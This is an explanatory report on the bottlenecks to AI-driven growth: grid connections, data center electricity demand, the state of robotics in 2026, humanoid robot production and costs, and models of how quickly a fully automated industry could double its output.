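A solar farm is worth little without a grid connection. Before approving a connection, the grid operator studies whether the new plant would overload any lines and who should pay for upgrades. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US plants completed in 2023 had typically requested a connection about five years earlier. At the end of 2024, projects totaling about 2,300 GW were waiting for a connection, nearly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants, and most will never be built. AI can speed up the studies, but it can't yet build the lines that new plants need. Google is developing AI tools for the studies with PJM, the largest US grid operator.

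Permits can take even longer. Planning and permitting for SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years before construction began in 2023. AI could help draft applications and environmental reviews, but landowners could still object and courts would still hear appeals.

Equipment is scarce too. Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage, commonly take two to four years to arrive. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously because a boom in orders collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories.

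Financing costs matter most for plants that use no fuel, since their owners pay nearly the whole cost up front. A $1 million solar plant financed over 25 years needs payments of about $64,000 a year at 4% interest but $110,000 at 10%. An identical plant with equal sunshine would therefore produce power that costs around 70% more in a country where lenders see high risks and charge the higher rate.

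Some countries add renewable capacity much faster than others. In 2025 China commissioned nearly 370 GW of solar capacity, while the United States installed 49 GW of all renewables combined, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Pakistan added around 10 GW of solar, almost all of it in small systems close to where the power is used. Such systems don't have to wait for new transmission lines.

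### Electricity demand from data centers

Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030. Their electricity use grew 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused centers grew 50%. But data centers accounted for only about a twelfth of the growth in world electricity demand that year, and solar output alone grew by more than their total consumption.

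Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) models electricity demand as the amount of computing times the energy used per unit. With no gains in efficiency, US demand from AI data centers reaches 830 TWh in 2050, about a tenth of the country's electricity use. This electricity demand could be about 150% higher if demand for AI responds more strongly to rising incomes, and would be much lower with steady efficiency gains.

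A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on what the grid has to build for it and who pays. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 TWh, or $100 per MWh. A data center that uses another 2 TWh and needs no upgrades lowers this to $83, because the same costs are spread over more electricity. If it needs upgrades that cost $300 million a year and all customers share that cost, the figure rises to $108. If the data center pays for its own upgrades, other customers still pay $100 or less.

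Prices have already jumped in some places. The grid operator PJM serves a region that includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. PJM's auction price for guaranteed generating capacity rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and later auctions hit a price cap. The market's independent monitor blamed data centers, including ones not yet built, for much of the increase.

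The same demand also brings investment in new supply. Technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power, and one has signed a contract for a battery with four times the energy capacity of the previous record-holder. Some developers are turning to onsite gas plants instead of waiting for the grid. The IEA estimates that these plants could supply 15 to 27 GW to data centers by 2030, but a reliable onsite supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves. The plants also compete with utilities for scarce turbines. AI will therefore probably raise electricity prices in the next few years where grids are full. It could lower costs in the 2030s if data center orders lead manufacturers to build more factories for turbines, transformers and batteries.

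A wider AI boom would also add to energy demand. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy use by 1–4% in 2035. That estimate assumes growth mainly in office work and other services, which use little energy. Robots and the factories that make them would use far more energy.

### Breakthroughs or construction?

Industry in sunny places doesn't need a breakthrough to get cheap power. A factory next to a solar farm can avoid most grid costs and run through most nights on batteries. At Ember's prices, the factory's power would cost about $76 per MWh. After three more doublings of solar and battery output, that would fall to about $39, possibly by 2040. Industries that use a lot of energy could move to where power is cheapest, as aluminum smelters once moved close to hydroelectric dams.

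Homes and businesses in a cloudy northern city are harder to supply. They depend on long power lines and backup for winter, and neither has become steadily cheaper. A scientific advance could help a great deal here, such as cheap seasonal storage, a better way of making fuel from electricity, or a reactor that factories could mass-produce. Halving the delivered price of energy there within a decade looks unlikely before the 2040s.

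Better science can also reduce the amount of construction needed. If AI helped make panels that turned 30% of sunlight into electricity instead of 24%, a solar farm would need a fifth fewer panels for the same output, and less land, framing and labor. Someone would still have to install the remaining panels, but solar farms should be among the easier construction jobs to automate because the panels are identical and stand in long rows on open ground. Replacing equipment in an old city substation would require a far more capable robot.

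## When could robots do most physical work?

Robots might do most of the world's physical work by about 2040, but only if they become competent within a few years and factories then multiply at close to wartime speed. The late 2040s or later is more likely. In 2026 the best robots handle goods reliably in warehouses arranged for them, but in unfamiliar homes they fail at simple chores almost half the time.

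To do most physical work, a robot has to perceive its surroundings and decide what to do. Most industrial robots do neither and instead repeat movements an engineer programmed, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames.

### Why physical skill has lagged

Language models learned from text that people had put online, but hardly anyone had recorded the movements and forces of physical work. TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* reports a common industry view that a general-purpose robot model needs at least 10 million hours of good interaction data. About 500,000 hours existed worldwide in early 2026. The 10 million figure is a guess, because nobody has built such a model yet.

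Most of those recordings also leave out touch. Robot hands have nothing comparable to the pressure-sensitive receptors in human hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a human hand has about 17,000 of them, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

Mistakes are also more serious in physical work. An AI system can discard a wrong proof and try again, but a robot can't undo breaking a glass. Small error rates add up over many steps. If a robot gets each step of a 20-step chore right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors, it finishes the chore only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 98% of the time. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that robots that only move around have an easier job. A robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room,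 but not when it grasps a glass.

Large robots can also hurt people. Edwards (2025) reports in *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* that Brooks advises staying at least 3 meters away from a full-size walking robot. Robots can't do jobs like helping an elderly person out of bed unless people can safely be close to them.

### How robots learn

Much of the training data comes from human operators. An operator wears a headset, or moves a duplicate of the robot's arm, and performs a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson guesses that this gives a precision of 1 to 3 centimeters, which is enough for folding towels. The operator can feel little of what the robot touches, so the recordings contain little information about force. The method is also expensive to scale up.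 *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements but completed only 57% of the tasks in a simulated household test.

Recordings of people are cheaper because people do chores anyway. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Figure, a California robot maker, adds about 35 minutes of recordings to a similar dataset every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. At that rate, the dataset would gain 10 million hours in about 200 days. But the recordings show human movements, which the model still has to convert into movements for a robot with a different body.

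In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practice at once without breaking anything. This works well for walking and navigation but less well for handling objects, because friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately.

Robots can also learn by trial and error on real tasks. The startup Physical Intelligence used this method in 2025 to make its robots faster and more reliable. But this practice happens in real time, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt.

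Leading developers combine these sources by first training one large model on varied data, then adjusting it with recordings of the particular task. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, Toyota's research institute found that models trained this way performed as well as or better than models trained separately for each task on nearly all tasks.

A language model can plan for a robot, but it is too slow to control every movement. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms without any special robot training. The model used camera images to choose where the hand should go next, and a faster program calculated the joint angles and moved the motors. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts this way, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When Astra tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly,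 which required 50 commands a second, it couldn't keep up, and the robot ran for only five seconds.

### Tests in 2026

In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes that its robots had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels, and succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without recordings of people (Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). There were 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The rules were strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure. But Figure had trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere, so the test shows that they can handle new rooms and objects, but not whether they can do new kinds of work. The robots were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling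 Law* (2026) reports that in one video a robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can attempt tasks missing from its training data. The Decoder reports that the model folded T-shirts with 80% success on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced human operators using that robot for the first time did about as well, according to the same report. The model's results can depend heavily on how instructions are worded. In an early experiment with an air fryer, its success rate rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour of rewording, Business Ghana reports.

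General-purpose models are improving fastest. The robotics company XDOF runs a test of 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% (量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026)). The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done before in this test.

Robots do much better at narrow jobs in controlled settings. Rivière and Denain collected these results up to February 2026:

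| Task | Best success rate | Speed compared with a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99%, in commercial use | About the same |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% over 24 hours | 60% |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration | A quarter |
| Threading a shoelace | 83% | A fifth |
| Folding jeans | 75% | A tenth or less |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Only fragments of the task | Unknown |

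The napkin robot needed no help for the whole 24 hours, but that is unusual. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of tests on four openly available robot models, reports that the best one achieved 5% of a person's output when picking up and placing objects, and needed human help about every four minutes. Even a satisfied customer of Physical Intelligence keeps a remote team to step in when robots get stuck.

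### How many humanoids are there, and who buys them?

Estimates of how many humanoids (robots with roughly human bodies) companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Three of the counts below come from ChinaTechNews (2026). The IDC figure comes from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), and the highest count comes from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

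| Who counted | Robots covered | Shipments, January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Chinese national industry group | Chinese makers | Over 40,000 |

Chinese companies made about 97% of the total in both the lowest and highest counts. The industry group didn't disclose its method, but the gap likely has two causes. Some counts may include unsold or undelivered robots that others leave out, and some may define humanoids more broadly. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. These figures are within 10% of each other, so differing definitions probably explain more of the gap. Unitree's running total of about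 18,000 excludes robots on wheels, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), while other counts may include them.

Analysts disagree even more about how buyers use the machines. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments. TMTPost reports that the bank Nomura puts them at only 3% to 5%, with consumers and entertainment taking about 30% each, governments 20% and education 15%. A robot that greets shoppers could count as either commercial or entertainment, which may explain part of the difference. Counterpoint found that robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter (Yicai, *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台*, 2026). Few humanoids seem to be replacing factory workers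 yet, and factories that want one often choose wheels over legs for stability.

### Prices and payback

Humanoid robot prices have dropped quickly. Unitree's average humanoid sold for about $89,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in 2025, and its small R1 model now starts at about $4,500. Robots built for harder work cost more. Rivière and Denain list Figure's robot at $130,000, and Fortune (2026) reports that Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 to build, compared with $35,000 for the parts in a Chinese one.

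Whether a robot pays for itself depends less on its price than on its speed and how much help it needs. Suppose a factory robot costs $60,000 installed, and its owner schedules it for 20 hours a day, 300 days a year. It is down a fifth of the time, which leaves 4,800 working hours a year. A human worker costs $25 an hour, a technician who supervises the robots costs $40 an hour, and maintenance and electricity cost $10,000 a year.

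| | Human speed, 10 robots per technician | Half speed, 10 robots | Quarter speed, 10 robots | Half speed, 3 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of work per year | $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Supervision | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $80,000 |
| Maintenance and electricity | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly saving | $86,000 | $26,000 | −$4,000 | −$30,000 |
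| Payback | 8 months | 2.3 years | Never | Never |

In the last two cases, the owner would lose money even if the robot were free. Most current robots outside warehouses would fall into one of these cases. If a robot needs a minute of help after every four minutes of work, one technician can look after five robots at most.

The bank Citigroup has claimed payback times as short as 36 weeks, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The robot in this example would pay for itself that quickly only at full human speed. The investment firm William Blair expects humanoids to cost less than $10 an hour to run by the early 2030s, but a slower robot needs more than an hour to do an hour's worth of human work. If the half-speed robot lasted five years, it would already cost about $10 per hour of operation, but $19 for each hour's worth of human work. Where workers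 and technicians cost a third as much, the half-speed robot would take 30 years to pay for itself.

### Production by 2030

If robots became good enough, manufacturers would still need time to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that at the end of 2027 robots can suddenly do most manual tasks and buyers will pay for as many as they can get. They then ask how fast factories could be producing humanoids by the end of 2030.

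The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, along with other types. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry bought any. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, so Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Hands with many motorized joints could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower that figure.

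New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Their estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots, and it depends on a surge in demand that hasn't happened yet. Without that surge, Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million shipments in 2030, according to Fortune, while a forecast reported by TechNode is 500,000.

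Supplies of raw materials could tighten at high rates of robot production. According to Policy Gradients, making ten million robots a year would require about 12% of today's supply of heavy rare earths, which are used in strong magnets.

### Can general AI master the robots that already exist?

Optimists think software is the main thing missing. Human operators already do useful work through robots that give them almost no sense of touch, so a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do at least as much with the same hardware. In support of this view, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to produce a recognizable painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. If language models keep doubling their robotics scores every few months as a side effect of general progress, the shortage of robot data may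 matter less than the industry assumes.

Brooks thinks this misreads why machine learning succeeded elsewhere. Speech recognition and image labeling worked, he argues, because engineers had spent decades learning to capture and transmit sound and pictures while preserving what people need to understand them. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, so more video won't supply the missing information. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity, and he calls the idea that they will replace human workers like for like within decades "pure fantasy thinking." Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

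His best evidence is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anesthetized, and she drops matches and takes about four times as long. The experiment shows how much touch helps, but she still lit the match, although she could feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which many robots can't. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed could be useful in plenty of jobs.

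The 2026 results fit both views. A robot can handle towels and toys largely by sight, so Figure's success in 30 homes doesn't refute Brooks. Astra succeeded with the puzzle piece in only 2 of 20 tries, which is the kind of failure he predicted. But the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If that holds up, robots can learn at least some delicate contact tasks when the setting never changes. Sorting, carrying and cleaning will therefore probably come well before plumbing, repairs and nursing care.

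### The self-driving record

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a widely available service. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University van steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be using the cars within five years. The project, now called Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars in five US metropolitan areas. They drove fewer than one in 10,000 of the miles that Americans traveled by road that year.

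Most of the delay came from rare events. American drivers kill someone about once every 80 million miles, so even millions of uneventful test miles can't show that a car is as safe as a person. One bad accident can also end a program. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo took a slower approach, and by its own figures, its cars have had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

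A robot that folds towels behind a fence doesn't need that kind of record, because its failures do little damage. Warehouse and factory robots could spread much faster than driverless cars did. Robots that lift patients or cook near children will have to prove they are safe, much as driverless cars did. Their job is also harder than driving, because a car does one task and tries never to touch anything.

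### How many robots would half of physical work take?

Suppose 2 billion people do mainly physical work, each for 2,000 hours a year. A robot that works at human speed for 4,800 hours a year would do the work of 2.4 people, so doing half of this work would take about 420 million robots. Suppose also that each robot lasts eight years.

If factories make 10 million robots in 2031 and double their output every two years, the world reaches that number in 2039. If they start at 3 million and grow 25% a year, it takes until 2047. In both cases, factories would by then be making over 100 million robots a year, more than the vehicles carmakers build today. A rich country could get there years earlier. The United States, with perhaps 60 million people in mainly physical jobs, would need only about 12 million robots.

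Both dates assume that by 2031 robots can do the work at human speed with little help. No robot tested in 2026 comes close to that across a wide range of jobs, but general-purpose models are improving quickly enough that reaching that level by 2031 can't be ruled out. Each year of delay would push both dates back by about a year.

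## How fast could automated industry reproduce itself?

The robot counts in the last section were based on factories growing at rates seen before in human industry. If robots could also build the factories, along with the mines, steel mills and power plants that supply them, physical output could grow much faster, in what is known as an industrial explosion. The most detailed estimates suggest that fully automated industry could take four or five years to double its output the first time, and one to three years for each doubling after that. These figures are for what is physically possible, and they depend on robots being able to do nearly everything.

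### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages, each faster than the one before.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them as they work. AI also improves whole factories and coordinates large projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and management. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. They expect a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs. They base this partly on evidence that the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that top companies are about three times as productive as average ones.

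The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Good companies are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Builders who pour ten times as much concrete also need ten times as much cement, which would take new cement plants.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. No single robot would have to copy itself. Instead, a network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network had reproduced all of its own equipment. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two rough ways, and both give about a year:

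- US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Working day and night under better management could halve the time.
- A humanoid that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots, and building them quickly, would stretch this to a year or more.

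By comparison, the world's robot population took six years to double most recently.

Growth could then accelerate, because halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which robots can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar expect each halving of cost to take between one and five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three, the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling, which is close to the learning rate of solar panels. In that case, if the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The robot population would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. But this assumes that everything the robots need gets cheaper at the same rate, and mining and power lines have no record of doing so.

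The third stage is molecular-scale manufacturing, in which machines too small to see build objects out of individual molecules. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that smaller machines should copy themselves faster, because a manipulator arm moves at about the same speed whatever its size, but a smaller arm has less distance to cover. A machine a thousandth as long should therefore need a thousandth of the time to copy itself.

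Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the upper limit on how fast industry could reproduce itself. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. This is good evidence that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but flies start with ready-made food, while industry has to smelt ore and make computer chips. Energy could also limit the pace. In the comments under *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, readers discussed how long a solar panel takes to produce the energy used to make it, which is currently about a year. One replied that this isn't a physical limit, since duckweed also lives on sunlight and can double in a few days. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, so this stage is far more speculative than the other two.

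### Why industry would start later than software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the software feedback loop and to run more slowly at first. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, it has more data for AI to learn from, and mistakes in it do less damage.

AI is also improving faster than robots are. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Davidson and Hadshar think the efficiency of robots doubles every one to four years. The biggest difference may be that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model on chips it already owns, whereas a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots.

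Industry does have one advantage over software, because automated factories can multiply without new ideas, while software improves only when a person or an AI thinks of something new. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for industry than for software.

### Input-output tables and a two-industry economy

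Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a much more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much electricity aluminum smelters buy and how much aluminum aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

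The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. This rate is called the maximum reinvestment growth rate, or the von Neumann growth rate.

A hypothetical economy has free labor and only two industries, machines and steel. Making $100 worth of machines a year takes $100 worth of equipment and $50 worth of steel. Making that steel takes another $100 worth of equipment, such as furnaces. All the equipment comes from the machine industry, and a tenth of it wears out each year.

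| Industry | Output per year | Equipment needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | $100 | $100 |
| Steel | $50 | $100 |

The economy has $200 worth of equipment and makes $100 worth of new machines a year. Replacing worn-out equipment takes $20 of that, which leaves $80 for expansion. The maximum growth rate is therefore 80/200, or 40% a year.

If the industries also need $10 worth of robots to do the work, the same output takes $210 worth of equipment, and the growth rate falls slightly, to 0.38. If the robots cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.23. Running all the equipment for twice as many hours has a larger effect. With free labor, output would double while wear stayed about the same, and the growth rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

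For many industries, the same calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is the part that industries use up as they produce, such as the steel in the example. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Only one value of g balances the equation with positive output in every industry, and that is the maximum growth rate. Binder solved the equation for 398 US industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centers.

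### Results for the United States

Binder gives growth as a continuous rate, which is lower than the equivalent yearly percentage. At a rate of 0.56, output grows 75% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years (0.69 divided by the rate). Each row below adds an assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Rate at current use of equipment | Doubling time | Rate with round-the-clock use | Doubling time |
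| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labor | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Labor from robots and computers | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Round-the-clock use still allows time for maintenance and for equipment to cool. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people trade off consuming now against consuming more later. Its slower rate equals 26% a year, just below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

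No large economy has sustained growth anywhere near that fast. According to a comment under the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, South Korea's stock of physical capital once grew by about 13% a year. The results aren't peculiar to the United States. In coarser tables for 18 rich countries, the average rate with free labor, excluding two countries with unreliable data, was 0.54, the same as the US rate. Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39.

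Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that economies don't already grow this fast because extra factories are useless without workers to run them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.) People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make workers, far more output could go into expansion.

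The robots in the calculation are much better than today's. Each costs $30,000 and does a person's work around the clock. If that work is worth $30 an hour, the robot pays for itself in six weeks. The factory robot in the last section took eight months to pay for itself at human speed, and would never have done so at a quarter of that speed.

Binder also tested a case in which robots cost ten times as much and replacing people took ten times as much computing power. The growth rate fell from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time rose from 1.2 to 2.1 years. His article calls the effect of a tenfold cost increase insignificant, which understates a 40% drop. Still, growth remains fast because robots and data centers make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing version of the economy. Construction makes up about 20% and machinery 17%, which is 16 times machinery's current share.

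### Delays, metals and fuel

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, but most factories take one to two years. Builders buy materials gradually, so the average delay between buying them and using the factory is about half the construction time. An average delay of one year for buildings lowers the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.60. Delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment lower it to 0.46.

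Faster growth would also use up the best mineral deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today. An economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But metal mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, the maximum rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77.

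Oil is a more serious problem. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 billion to 1 trillion of the about 1.5 trillion barrels that remain recoverable. An economy five times as large would need more oil than that. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it uses today to produce 30 times as much. Binder's numbers support that objection for oil, so continued growth would require other sources of energy.

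With equipment running around the clock, an economy powered entirely by solar panels and four-hour batteries could grow at a rate of at most 0.45 per year, using costs projected for 2030. One powered by nuclear reactors could reach 0.50 per year. At these rates, the economy would double in about a year and a half, assuming no construction delays and no consumption. The solar estimate is optimistic because four hours of storage won't last through the night, and neither estimate includes new transmission lines.

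### The first doubling takes longest

An economy can't start growing at its maximum rate right away, because today's industries make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. A simple formula gives an idea of the delay. Suppose investors put a share s of the existing economy's output, Y, into a separate automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows according to

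dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the sector has K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. If each dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, the sector matches the existing economy when K = vY. Total output has then doubled, assuming the old economy stays the same size, and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

The United States invests about 13% of its output in physical capital, and its capital is worth roughly three times its yearly output (v = 3).

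| Maximum reinvestment growth rate (g) | First doubling if s = 13% | First doubling if s = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 | 7.2 years | 24 years |
| 0.56 | 4.7 years | 13 years |
| 0.79 | 3.7 years | 9.8 years |

At a growth rate of g = 0.56, investing 130 times less makes the first doubling take less than three times as long. So a small company or country could start an industrial explosion, if it could buy what it needed from the rest of the world. Halving g causes a longer delay relative to the size of the change, because slower growth compounds over the whole period.

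The formula assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the new sector needs. Binder also modeled the transition for 71 industries, requiring that people never consume less than they do today. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy grows most slowly because it is already a large industry and its plants need a lot of capital.

If the economy invests up to half of its output and construction delays average six months, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. So if full automation became possible in 2035, energy output could double by about 2039 or 2040 and again by about 2042. With 30% of output invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

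In the model, industry produces more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. That is close to the last section's faster case, which reached 420 million eight years after production hit 10 million a year. But the model has a single planner who knows in advance which industries to expand. Real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others, and many would wait to see whether the first automated factories made money.

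### What if robots can't do everything?

Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has revealed very little about how likely it is. The biggest uncertainty is full automation, which the calculations assume from the start.

Binder argues that AI that could do every remote job could also operate robots, since some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. Like other optimists about robots, he thinks they mainly need better control. The tests in the last section only partly support his argument, because general-purpose models still struggle with tasks that depend on touch.

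He also replies that automation doesn't have to be complete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move to those tasks as the others were automated, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers. That is a little over four doublings, which might take a decade or so. Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then.

This is a strong reply if most people can learn the remaining tasks. Suppose an economy has 100 million workers, and the tasks that robots can't do take up 5 million workers' time. If all 100 million could do those tasks, output could grow twentyfold. If the tasks required rare skills that only 10 million people could learn, output could only double. The limit also depends heavily on the share of work that remains. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, output could grow at most fivefold, even if everyone could do it.

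### Would production methods stay the same?

Binder's main calculations assume American production methods from 2017, with robots and computers replacing people. This probably makes his growth rates too low. An automated factory wouldn't need offices, parking lots or a payroll department. Its owners could also buy cheaper machines that wore out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

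Some old production methods might suit an automated economy better than modern ones. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people than a modern mill but used less machinery for each ton of steel. Needing more workers became a disadvantage as wages rose, but the older method would help an economy with cheap robot labor and scarce machinery. Combining changes like these could raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. These higher estimates are less certain because they assume a mix of production methods that no company has used together.

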